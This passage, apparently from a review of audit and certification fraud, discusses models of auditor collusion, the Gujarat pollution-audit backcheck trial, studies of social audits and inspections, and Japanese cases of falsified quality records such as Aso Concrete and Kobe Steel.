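This model may not fully apply to certification. In the model, the buyer runs the audit and suffers if the site is unsafe, whereas a certifier works for the company it audits and does not use the steel. The model also ends the order after one failed audit, while a certifier usually gives the client time to correct the problem. It is also unclear how often the backfiring condition holds in real factories. Plambeck and Taylor have only anecdotal evidence that it is common, and better evidence is hard to get because researchers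 can't easily count violations that were successfully hidden. The model gives good reason to doubt that more audits must mean less fraud, but it does not establish that certifiers should audit less.

### Random dates and a reason to confess

Wang and colleagues account for timing with a model in which something goes wrong at a random moment and only the company knows. An outside party that is harmed if the problem isn't fixed can pay for audits, and the company can pay to evade them. The outside party can also offer to cover part of the repair cost if the company discloses the problem.

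The best policy runs in cycles. After a clean audit there is a period with no visits, during which the company's share of any repair bill gradually rises. The share stops rising when it reaches the cost of evading an audit, since a company facing a larger bill would do better to hide the problem. From then on an audit can come at any time, and its chance of coming soon doesn't depend on how long the company has waited. If the audit finds nothing, the cycle starts again.

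Fixed audit dates are best only when evasion is costly and unreliable and the company cannot afford to repair the problem by itself. Management-system audits follow fixed dates whether or not these conditions hold. ISMS-AC's guidance in Japan also lacks half of the recommended bargain, because it offers no lighter sanction to a company that confesses. Levi's, the jeans maker, comes closer. According to Wang and colleagues, it ends the contract of a supplier that conceals a failure but works with one that discloses it.

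The policy depends on the outside party keeping its promises for years and having money to spend on other people's repairs. Certifiers have no money set aside for this, though they could offer a shorter suspension instead. The larger difficulty is that the problem in the model arises by accident, whereas a company that planned from the start to invent its test results has no mishap it might be glad to report.

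### When the auditor joins in

An auditor may also see the falsification and agree to keep quiet. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who use an auditor's reports to control a manager who knows more about the business than they do. The manager can bribe the auditor, and he will pay up to the amount an honest report would cost him. If the shareholders raise the punishment from 100 to 300, the largest bribe he will pay also rises from 100 to 300.

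To keep the auditor honest, shareholders must offer him a reward at least equal to what the bribe is worth to him. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) uses a simplified model that accounts for the difficulty of arranging secret payments. If half the value of a bribe is lost in the transfer, a reward of 150 can be enough to offset a bribe of 300. The required reward still grows with the punishment, so Kofman and Lawarrée find that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when shareholders could impose unlimited punishments.

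One model of auditing uses two kinds of auditor. The internal auditor costs nothing but may take bribes, while the external auditor costs money but never takes them. Shareholders may do best to send the external auditor at random. The model's assumption that external auditors never collude fits certification badly, because a certifier that is afraid of losing next year's audit has a reason to collude even without a bribe. A field experiment in Gujarat has tested whether auditors report differently when someone other than the audited company assigns and pays them.

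Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, consider two auditors who are both open to bribes. Suppose the manager has 100 to protect, so he can offer each auditor at most 50. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and receives a reward of, say, 60, while the liar pays a penalty of 60. An auditor who expects his colleague to lie does better to tell the truth and take 60 than to lie and keep a bribe of 50. If he expects his colleague to tell the truth, lying would bring him a bribe of 50 but a penalty of 60, leaving him 10 worse off. Both therefore report honestly.

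The scheme fails if the auditors can talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet year after year. The scheme also doubles the cost. Sending the second auditor only some of the time does not solve this unless the principal also sometimes tells him that he is the second, without letting the manager know. An auditor who knows that a colleague has taken a bribe can earn the reward by exposing him, so bribing the second auditor to stay silent would cost the manager too much.

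Preventing all collusion may cost more than it is worth. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) models a case where some auditors are honest, others are not, and nobody can tell which. A reward for refusing bribes then also goes to honest auditors, who would have refused anyway. Tolerating some collusion saves that money but weakens deterrence.

These models are all about bribery, so they leave out much of what goes wrong in ordinary audits. In the 1996 model with two auditors, both discover the truth without effort or mistakes, which rules out carelessness. The models also use "hard" evidence, meaning evidence that is verifiable but can be hidden. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999) gives this definition and lists Kofman and Lawarrée's work among the studies that use such evidence. In these models, an auditor can suppress a genuine test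 report, but neither he nor the manager can invent one.

*Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004) shows that audit frequency makes no difference if the auditor is honest, or if he colludes but can only conceal evidence. Once someone can falsify the evidence, frequency and accuracy both matter, which gives some support to more frequent audits. But auditors can't assume their findings are accurate when the client wrote the records. Sending a second auditor doesn't solve this, because two honest auditors who read the same altered test report will both pass the company.

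## What experiments and large sets of audit records show

A second auditor can check a report by going to the factory and repeating the measurement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which researchers, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, compared auditors' reports with fresh readings from the same chimneys and waste pipes. Most other research on auditing relies only on what the auditors reported.

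### The trial in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and the air, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules include safeguards familiar to certifiers. Audit team members need relevant degrees, the regulator recertifies each team every two years, and an audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator can also strike off an auditor who files false reports.

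Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. The low prices also suggested this. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, and most of the plants were in textiles. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to the trial's funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

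The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest in the old one.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
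| Backchecks | Only near the end of the trial, without the auditors' knowledge | 20% of readings, throughout the trial |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

In a backcheck, staff from an engineering college measured the same pollutants at the same place as the auditor, usually ten days later. These colleges could not audit the plants in the trial, so they had no clients among them to lose. Auditors in the new system knew that one reading in five would be backchecked, but the visits were unannounced.

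For the second year, the researchers calculated the average gap between each auditor's readings and the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000, so the bonus for accuracy did not raise the total bill.

### What the backchecks found

The difference was starkest for the dust and soot in boiler smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported 93% of plants as within the limit, including 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The backchecks put only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

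The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted to flatter his client would have no reason to hide an excellent result from a genuine sample, but one who never took a sample could avoid attention by reporting a figure slightly under the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up data, and the low audit prices make this easy to believe.

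Across all pollutants, about 56% of the backcheck readings met the standard, but auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points higher. False reporting was much less common in the new system, though it did not stop. The excess shrank by 23 points, or about 80%, which left about 5 points of false compliance. For boiler smoke, auditors in the new system still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

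Advance notice of the audits probably explains little of the 29-point gap. Auditors in both systems arranged their visits in advance, whereas the backchecks were unannounced. A plant could therefore have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards, and even an honest auditor's reading would then have been lower than the backcheck. But plants in the new system had the same notice and more reason to use it, and the gap there was only about 5 points.

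Nine audit firms worked in both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it, so the new system did more than attract honest firms. A stricter measure subtracts the backcheck from each reading to allow for real changes in pollution. On that measure, the difference within firms is in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

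### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is larger than the legal limit of 30.

The improvement came mainly from lower water pollution. The estimated change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

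The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Mostly the worst polluters cut their pollution, and the regulator's enforcement record suggests why. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from a truthful report. A certified company would also have little to fear if its certifier found falsified records and only asked for a corrective-action plan.

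The researchers also tested sending more inspectors. They raised government inspections from about two a year to four at a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This analysis was preliminary, and its estimates are too imprecise to prove that honest audits work better than frequent inspections. Still, the result gives some support to the theorists' doubt that more visits alone will change what a company does.

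### What the trial leaves open

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Backchecks would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor the following year.

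There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. The pollution that its auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when they began to receive bonuses for accuracy. Reported pollution had been falling until then, as expected if the plants were getting cleaner. But every auditor in the new system moved to bonus pay at the same time, so something else about the second year may have contributed to the jump.

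Near the end of the trial, audit firms that had recently had a reading backchecked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, possibly because they realised they could be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative. If it is right, the threat of a backcheck has some effect even when the client chooses and pays the auditor, so backchecks would be easier to introduce than a complete change in who hires auditors.

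In the Gujarat trial, the auditors produced the false numbers, usually to the client's benefit, so the results apply most directly to certifiers that help create false evidence. They are less informative about companies that deceive their certifiers. A backcheck could also expose such a company, but like any physical retest, it works only if what needs to be measured is still there.

Plants could also escape the audit by not filing a report. Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group did this in each year of the trial, although the law threatened them with closure. The dirtiest plants in the old system seem to have been especially likely not to file. Certification is usually voluntary, so a company with a lot to hide can avoid a strict certifier much more easily than a Gujarati textile plant can avoid a court-ordered audit.

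Two years also gave people little time to learn how to get round the new system, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and the college staff who check them could start to collude. They roughly estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant, against $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, but the benefits depend on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does. Certifiers could not easily make the same calculation, because a falsified test report may do no damage for years and then a great deal at once.

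### Who pays and who comes back

Social auditors check whether factories that supply well-known brands follow the brands' codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one of the largest social auditing companies conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The topics audited included child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety.

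Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare results at the same factory under different conditions. This removes the influence of a factory's permanent traits, such as its industry. The researchers also allowed for the year, the number of auditors and the number of previous audits at the factory. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Estimated difference in violations recorded |
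|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team is all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, but not statistically significant |

The effect of payment is about 8%, which looks modest beside the change in Gujarat. One reason may be that the buyers in this study nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid for its audit could not necessarily shop around for a lenient auditor. In Gujarat's old system, as in certification, the client chose and paid the auditor. Choosing the auditor may matter more than paying, though neither study separates the two.

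The result for returning auditors supports ISO's warning about familiarity. Short and colleagues suggest that an auditor who knows a factory looks again at the problems he noticed last time, and that he may come to share the managers' point of view. Both would reduce the number of violations he reports, even without a bribe. Managers at several auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same person back could save time and money, and few were concerned about it.

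The finding on training is the most relevant to false records, because the company's courses covered how to spot manipulated payrolls as well as national labour laws. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. More experienced auditors also found more violations, although the benefit shrank as experience grew. In interviews, managers of social auditors said that experience teaches auditors to detect child labour even when no children are present on the day of the audit. A graduate degree had no clear benefit. These results suggest that practice at spotting common tricks can raise an auditor's chance of recognising a false record (q in the detection formula), but the study does not report how many of the extra violations involved falsification.

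Interviews may also partly explain the difference between male and female teams. According to the social auditors, workers in many factories are mainly women and speak more openly to other women. The auditor's manner probably affects whether someone who knows that the timesheets are false says so. Mixed teams did about as well as all-female ones.

These results are observational, so they could have other explanations. The auditing company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes it less likely that certain auditors systematically went to worse factories. The findings also held in several smaller samples, including one that excluded each factory's first audit. Still, the researchers could not rule out unmeasured differences between the audits and called for randomised experiments.

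### Surprise visits

Surprisingly, unannounced audits recorded only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, about 3% of the average (p = 0.15). This suggests that the average benefit of surprise was small in these factories, though the data are also compatible with a difference of around half a violation.

Surprise visits might do little to expose falsified records because they are most useful against things a factory can change quickly, such as a blocked fire exit or an underage worker. If an accountant has kept a false payroll for two years, it is ready whenever the auditor arrives, and surprise helps only if the auditor also finds the genuine one.

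The surprise visits in Gujarat achieved more because the visitors measured the pollution themselves. An unannounced auditor who spends the day reading files loses most of this advantage. Comparing the number of people on the shop floor with that day's timesheets would be more useful. Short and colleagues did not compare different kinds of unannounced visit, so some may have worked well even though the average does not show it.

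Their figures on repeated audits are also hard to interpret. A factory's second audit recorded 0.9 fewer violations than its first, the third about 1.3 fewer than the second, and the fourth another 0.6 fewer. The factories may have corrected the problems that auditors pointed out, or they may have learned what auditors look for. Probably both happened, and either would reduce the number of recorded violations.

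### Tired inspectors

An audit can go wrong even when no one lies or has a financial reason to overlook problems. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, examined thousands of food-safety inspections and found that an inspector's schedule affected the results. Inspectors cited more violations at an establishment if the previous one they visited had been worse, even though the first visit should not have affected the second.

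Inspectors also issued fewer citations later in their working day. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, a press report on the research, reports that citations fell 3.2% with each further inspection in a day. Inspections that threatened to run past the end of the shift produced 5.1% fewer. If the first effect accumulates, the fourth restaurant of the day gets about 9% fewer citations than if it had been inspected first. This is similar in size to the effect of who pays in the supply-chain study, though restaurants and garment factories are too different for a close comparison.

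Ibanez and Toffel had plenty of data for comparing early and late visits, including 5,328 inspections that came first in an inspector's day and 3,618 that came second, according to their paper's online supplement. Management-system auditors usually spend at least a whole day with one client, so the pattern may not carry over directly. But a team that reaches the laboratory at half past four on the last afternoon probably asks fewer questions than it would have in the morning, and the company's guide often has some influence over the route.

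This is a form of carelessness, and a certifier can reduce it at little expense by changing the order of the work, without suspecting its auditors of anything. It could, for example, schedule the files that are easiest to falsify for the first morning. This would not stop a determined forger, but the auditor would be alert enough to notice signs such as twelve months of signatures in the same pen.

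### Competition for clients

An auditor who faces many rivals has more to lose from a strict report. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied vehicle-emissions tests that private garages carry out on behalf of New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and a garage could satisfy them by passing a car whose pollution would harm other people.

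Duflo and colleagues cite a similar example from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

In both emissions testing and certification, most customers want the certificate more than the examination. But changing certifiers takes time and paperwork, whereas drivers can try another garage the same afternoon. Some certification clients also want a demanding audit because they hope to learn from it, or because their own customers know which certifiers are strict. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy brought auditors higher fees even in Gujarat, but this was clearly not enough to keep them honest.

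Having fewer certifiers would not necessarily solve the problem either. A large firm should find it easier to refuse a certificate, because it has more reputation to protect and depends less on any one client. But Duflo and colleagues cite recent American experience as a warning that even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without a regulator. The accreditor's role is therefore important, since it is the only body in the certification chain that could routinely compare how strict certifiers are.

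### Evidence that certification does some good

Even so, some studies have found that certified organizations do better than uncertified ones. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that American plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, complied better with air-pollution law than plants without the certificate.

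Both studies have the advantage that their measures of success did not come from the certifier. It is harder to tell whether certification caused the difference, because well-run companies may find it easier to get a certificate and would have done well without one. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for this, but these methods cannot fully correct for it when companies decide for themselves whether to apply.

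Better average results also provide little evidence about falsification. If 90 of 100 certified companies improve and the other ten invent their test results, the average will still look good, and the ten may even grow faster because they save the cost of testing. Customers can reasonably count a certificate in a supplier's favour when choosing one, but they can't use an average to check whether the particular test report their building depends on is genuine.

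A company's practices between audits seem to matter more than its certificate. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, surveyed plants certified to ISO 14001 about how they used the standard. Plants that had made it part of their daily work improved their environmental performance more than those that had adopted it superficially, although both groups could show customers the same kind of certificate.

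In what researchers call ceremonial adoption, a company writes the procedures because the standard requires them, then works as it did before. In *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), Olivier Boiral drew on interviews to compare certification with an academic degree. Some organisations cared mostly about having the certificate and prepared for audits much as students cram for an exam.

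A company can adopt a standard ceremonially without falsifying anything, for example by holding a pointless meeting every quarter and keeping accurate minutes. But ceremonial adoption can easily lead to falsification. If the procedure calls for a daily check that nobody makes, someone will have to fill in the form before the auditor comes. A supervisor who signs 60 blank check sheets the evening before an audit has falsified 60 records, even if he thinks of it as catching up on paperwork.

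This kind of falsification is probably much more common than elaborate fraud in a laboratory, but surveys and interviews are a poor way to count it because people may not admit to it or may not think of it as falsification. It also has a different remedy. If a company drops a useless check, nobody has a reason to invent its results. Auditors may do more good by asking why a form exists than by only checking that it has been filled in.

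### Why none of this gives a rate of falsification

It would be useful to know what share of certified companies keep falsified records, but these studies measured other things.

| Study | What it compares | What it counts | Independent check of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Plants under old and new audit rules, assigned at random | Pollution readings and whether they met the standard | Yes, by backchecks |
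| Short and colleagues | Audits of the same factory under different conditions | Violations that auditors recorded | No |
| Ibanez and Toffel | Inspections at different points in an inspector's schedule | Violations that inspectors cited | No |
| Bennett and colleagues | Garages with more and fewer competitors | Cars that passed the test | No |

Counts of recorded violations are much better for comparing auditors than for estimating how many violations exist. If one team records an average of 6.5 violations per audit and another records 5.9 under comparable conditions, the second team has probably missed some. But the factories might average seven violations each, or 70. The difference between the teams would be the same in both cases, so nobody can use it to calculate how many violations both teams missed.

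The problem is worst for a company that falsifies well, because auditors record few or no violations there. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Karachi that social auditors certified in 2012 to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. A factory like that could look like one of the safest in a database of audits.

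The Gujarat figure is more useful because someone checked the facts. It is a 29-point difference between two averages, so it does not mean that 29% of audit evidence is false. It also comes from one region, where most plants made textiles, and concerns numbers that auditors reported. A certified company's own records might be much more or much less reliable.

A better estimate would require backchecks of certified companies chosen at random, including those with clean audits. The sample need not be enormous. If an accreditor checked one record at each of 400 companies and 5% were false, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. The companies would have to agree to the checks in advance without knowing when they would come or which record the accreditor would choose, and some would presumably refuse. Even then, the estimate would cover only records that can still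 be checked physically, such as the recorded strength of a steel bar in the warehouse, and not those that can't, such as the record of an inspection that a technician signed for last winter but may never have made.

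## Falsified records at certified Japanese manufacturers

Until someone rechecks certified companies at random, most evidence about falsified records will come from cases that became public. Japan has many of these, partly because ministries and certifiers there publish notices that name the company and give a reason. These reports are good evidence of how people falsified the records, how the fraud was exposed and what the certifier did next.

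### Aso Concrete

Aso Concrete Industry, the Fukuoka company that lost its JIS certification in November 2026, seems to have falsified its records because of leftover cement. Most of its concrete used ordinary Portland cement, but it also offered special types, such as a moderate-heat cement, that customers ordered much less often. It stored them all in four silo compartments. According to NetIB-News' *The Aso Concrete Industry Problem (1)* (2026), when the company had filled an order for special concrete and expected no other soon, it apparently mixed the remaining cement into other customers' concrete, which freed the compartment for another type. It added between 20 and 100 kilograms per cubic metre.

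JIS rules allow a plant to change the cement in a silo only if it first empties the silo or otherwise keeps the types apart. The certifier, the General Building Research Corporation of Japan (GBRC), also found that the company had deliberately used either more or less cement than the mix plans it gave buyers stated. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a small news site that quotes GBRC's notice, reports that both practices went on intermittently for a long time and that the company altered some quality-control records to hide them.

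A whistleblower exposed the fraud on 23 July 2026 by reporting it to Aso Corporation, the concrete company's ultimate parent through Aso Cement, rather than to the certifier, GBRC. GBRC later asked the concrete company to stop deliveries, and it stopped them from 12 September, according to the local broadcaster KBC. In a statement dated 20 October, the company admitted that it had mixed in unplanned cement. GBRC audited the plant on 22 October and withdrew the certification on 9 November, 109 days after the whistleblower's report.

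For the first 51 of those days, the plant could keep selling concrete under the JIS mark. The certifier, GBRC, may not have caused this delay, since it is unclear when it first heard about the fraud. When a whistleblower goes to the parent company, the company can correct the problem or hide it. In this case, a company in the group eventually informed the ministry responsible for construction.

GBRC needed only a one-day audit to confirm a fraud that had gone on since about 2021. The company had already confessed, so the auditors knew what to look for. In the detection formula, q had risen from some low value to nearly 1. Only a review of GBRC's earlier audits could show whether GBRC had been careless in them.

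An auditor might also have caught the company by checking its stocks. If the unplanned cement averaged 20 to 30 kilograms per cubic metre, as NetIB-News supposes, the 16,800 cubic metres of noncompliant concrete would contain 336 to 504 tonnes of it. The total amount of cement could still have matched the total amount of concrete, because one type may have replaced another. The auditor would have had to compare each type separately, for example the moderate-heat cement that came in with the moderate-heat concrete that went out. Even then, the supplier's invoices would be weak evidence if the supplier was Aso Cement, the company's parent.

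The JIS mark is a product certification, so GBRC had vouched for the concrete itself. Under Japan's Building Standards Act, concrete in foundations and main structural parts must either conform to JIS or have the minister's approval. A builder who used Aso's concrete could rely on the mark to show that it conformed to JIS. After the withdrawal, the authorities had to find out where the concrete had gone and whether each structure was sound.

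The day after the withdrawal, the ministry told the company to trace the concrete, explain the situation to customers and local building authorities, check its other products and open an enquiry desk. The concrete had gone to about 142 companies, according to the daily newspaper Nikkan Sports. By 30 November the ministry had counted 193 sites, all in Fukuoka Prefecture: 134 buildings, 21 public works, 31 private facilities such as car parks, and seven sites still under investigation.

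In December, KBC reported that some of the concrete was in drainage channels on the site of Fukuoka Airport's new control tower. The ministry replied that the concrete had passed strength tests during construction and that it expected no effect on the airport. The test results are reassuring about the drains, but a strength test is a poor way to detect a substitution, since concrete made with the wrong cement may still be strong enough.

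The search for the concrete depends heavily on the company that falsified the records. It also goes back only to 2021, and it is unclear whether the mixing began then. Renho, an opposition politician, asked about earlier years in a parliamentary committee on 3 December. Nikkan Sports reported that an economy ministry official said only that an investigating committee was working to establish the facts. She also asked about the two people listed as contacts for worried customers. According to earlier press reports, they had been in charge of the plant and its quality control during the fraud. The company replaced them on 1 December.

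### Other concrete makers

GBRC had handled a similar case two years earlier. Seibu Namakon's three plants in Nikko, Tochigi Prefecture, had been certified since 2008 or 2011. GBRC audited the company on 18 July, 29 July and 27 August 2024. According to the Kanto Bureau, it withdrew the certification of all three plants on 18 September, 62 days after the first audit. GBRC found wrong mixes and altered records, and also found that Seibu had long issued fictitious delivery notes with the JIS mark.

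Fictitious delivery notes leave an auditor with less to check than altered ones, because there is no concrete to test, whereas an engineer could drill out and test what Aso's customers received. An auditor who asks for the batch record matching a fictitious note should still find a gap, unless someone invented that record too. Neither the Kanto Bureau nor GBRC disclosed who first raised concerns. Three audits in six weeks suggest that GBRC was following up a suspicion, which could have come from an insider, a customer or one of its own auditors.

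In its notice on Seibu's Imaichi plant, GBRC cites a clause of the JIS certification ordinance that covers serious failures. It used the same clause in January 2026 against a concrete plant in Kutchan, Hokkaido, after an extra audit found serious faults in the control of products and manufacturing. In that case, GBRC only suspended use of the mark, and it did not mention falsification. The certifier can evidently either suspend use of the mark or withdraw the certificate under this clause, and it may choose withdrawal when a plant has tried to hide a failure.

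Denka Namacon Toyama does not quite fit this explanation. GBRC withdrew its certification in November 2022, partly because the company had mixed concrete left over from deliveries with fresh concrete and shipped it. The Hokuriku Regional Development Bureau, a branch of the construction ministry, did not mention altered records in its account. However, the company is unlikely to have shipped leftover concrete by accident, so GBRC may have given more weight to intent than to the state of its records.

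Aso's figures are not exceptional for the industry. Nihon Jiji Shimbun also reports that from 2006 until April 2018, four Kanto Ube Concrete Industry plants used limestone from a different source than the company had specified. The concrete went to 2,560 sites in and around Tokyo. The company told the ministry that an outside body had found no effect on quality. The newspaper again does not mention altered records, but the case shows that customers can go more than a decade without noticing that they have received something other than what they ordered.

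### Kobe Steel

In October 2017, Kobe Steel, then Japan's third-largest steelmaker, said that about 500 customers had received products with falsified specifications. JIS certifiers then carried out extra audits at each of the group's sites.

Kobe Steel's *Status of JIS certification* (2020) has 34 entries for different plants and products. The certifier left the certification in place for 26 of them, including those for steel plate, wire rope, bolts and welding materials. Nearly all the losses were in aluminium and copper.

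The Hatano plant, which makes copper tubes for air conditioners and refrigerators, received the most severe sanctions. The Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA) withdrew its JIS certification for seamless tubes on 26 October 2017 and for insulated tubes on 15 November. Gulf Times reported that the plant also lost its ISO 9001 certificate. Three other copper and aluminium plants had their ISO 9001 certificates suspended for up to six months.

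In December, JQA withdrew the JIS certification of Shinko Metal Products, another copper company in the group, and suspended the Moka aluminium plant's JIS certification on the same day. Three days earlier, a different certifier, JIC Quality Assurance (JICQA), had suspended three certifications at the Chofu aluminium works.

The companies' announcements do not fully explain why some plants received only a suspension. Kobe Steel (2017) said only that Chofu had problems in its quality management system, and gave no reason for the harsher sanction at Hatano. The choice of certifier cannot be the whole explanation, because JQA imposed both sanctions on the same day. JQA presumably considered the failures at Shinko Metal Products more serious, or thought that Moka could repair its system without starting again.

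A suspension could last as long as a withdrawal. JICQA lifted the suspensions at Chofu in February 2020, after almost 27 months. Hatano regained its certification for seamless tubes after 27 months, and Shinko Metal Products after slightly more. Only Moka was noticeably quicker, taking 19 months. The six-month limit that certifiers often set for ISO 9001 suspensions evidently did not apply to the JIS mark. Kobe Steel did not plan to reapply for certification of the insulated tubes because it expected too little demand for them.

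Hatano and Shinko Metal Products also changed certifiers, gaining certification from JICQA after JQA had withdrawn theirs. The wait of more than two years and JICQA's suspension of Chofu make it less likely that they changed certifiers to find a more lenient auditor.

The financial effect of losing the JIS mark varied greatly. JIS products made up about 40% of Hatano's sales by weight, although some customers agreed to keep buying without the mark. At Chofu, they brought in roughly 3 billion yen, about 1% of the aluminium and copper division's annual sales of 323.3 billion yen, and the works could still sell equivalent products without the mark. Losing it is a weak deterrent for a plant like that. Losing ISO 9001 certification may cost more, since Kobe Steel's spokesman acknowledged that Hatano might have to stop some shipments if customers' contracts required the certificate.

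Shinko Wire Stainless, another company in the group, lost its JIS certification for spring wire in June 2016, about 16 months before the scandal became public. Kobe Steel includes this loss in the same list but does not give the reason. If it was falsified data, a certifier had already acted on one part of the problem while the rest continued.

The scandal overlapped with one at Nissan. In November 2017, after news of improper final inspections, the carmaker said its plants had lost their ISO 9001 certification for vehicles made for the Japanese market.

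### Suspended on a report, withdrawn after an audit

A certifier can suspend an ISO 9001 certificate quickly once the company has admitted improper practices. On 23 December 2021, Mitsubishi Electric announced improper quality-control practices at its Kamakura Works involving electronic road toll equipment. Its certifier, Bureau Veritas, suspended the ISO 9001 certificate 25 days later, from 17 January 2022. "Improper practices" could mean falsified records or skipped checks, and the notice of suspension did not specify which.

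The suspended certificate covered positioning, observation and microwave communication systems as well as toll equipment. But according to Mitsubishi Electric (2022), the works kept a separate certificate for quality management in aerospace and defence. Buyers of defence and toll equipment could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about quality control at the same site.

Another certifier, LRQA, suspended the ISO 9001 certificate of Hitachi Zosen Marine Engine, a maker of diesel engines, on 18 July 2024. LRQA cited a report of deliberate quality misconduct but did not name its source. The suspension was still in force on 11 November, 116 days later.

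LRQA's list of sanctions from that November also records six certificate withdrawals over the previous year, including those of Toshiba Elevator, the railway-vehicle maker Niigata Transys and a Panasonic business that makes electronic materials. In each case, LRQA wrote that a special audit had confirmed deliberate quality misconduct or data falsification. This suggests that LRQA suspends a certificate when it receives a credible report and withdraws it once its own auditors have confirmed the facts. The list has only one suspension, so this interpretation is plausible but not established.

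Several of these companies lost only part of their certification. LRQA removed one Osaka factory from the certificate of Benkan Kikoh, a maker of pipe fittings, and the inspection groups' maintenance work from Toshiba Elevator's. Partial removal is fairer to the staff of other sites and departments, but a customer who only asks whether the company holds ISO 9001 might still be told that it does.

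### Invented meetings at a public laboratory

The most detailed account of how false records passed repeated audits comes from the National Institute of Health Sciences, which is a government research institute, not a manufacturer. It held an accreditation for laboratory testing rather than a management-system certificate, so the accreditor, JAB, audited it directly. But JAB examined much the same documents as a certifier would, including the quality manual, meeting minutes and internal audit reports.

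On 28 December 2022, someone at the institute told the deputy director that JAB's auditors had received false documents on 4 November. The institute appointed an outside committee led by a lawyer. In findings published in December 2023, the committee concluded that the head of the accredited division had falsified records since taking the job in August 2016.

The division head had written minutes for meetings that never took place and signed them on behalf of colleagues, one of whom was on leave that day. The committee found the same with internal audits. Both named auditors had taken a training course for the role, but neither had carried out the reported audit. The quality manual bore a seal with the director's name that the director did not recognise. The committee thought the division head had probably obtained the seal.

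JAB also required two technicians to run a practical test before the visit. One was about to travel abroad, so the other ran it alone. The division head told this technician to leave space in the laboratory's entry log for the absent colleague to fill in later. The technician refused, handed in an accurate log and kept a copy. The file for JAB contained a different log, with both technicians' names in someone else's handwriting. The committee later used the copy as evidence.

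JAB reassessed the laboratory every four years and made two smaller visits in between, so it must have audited the division about five times during the fraud. It did notice that too much of the work depended on one person, who was in charge of both the testing and its quality control. That person also prepared the documents and dealt with the auditors almost alone.

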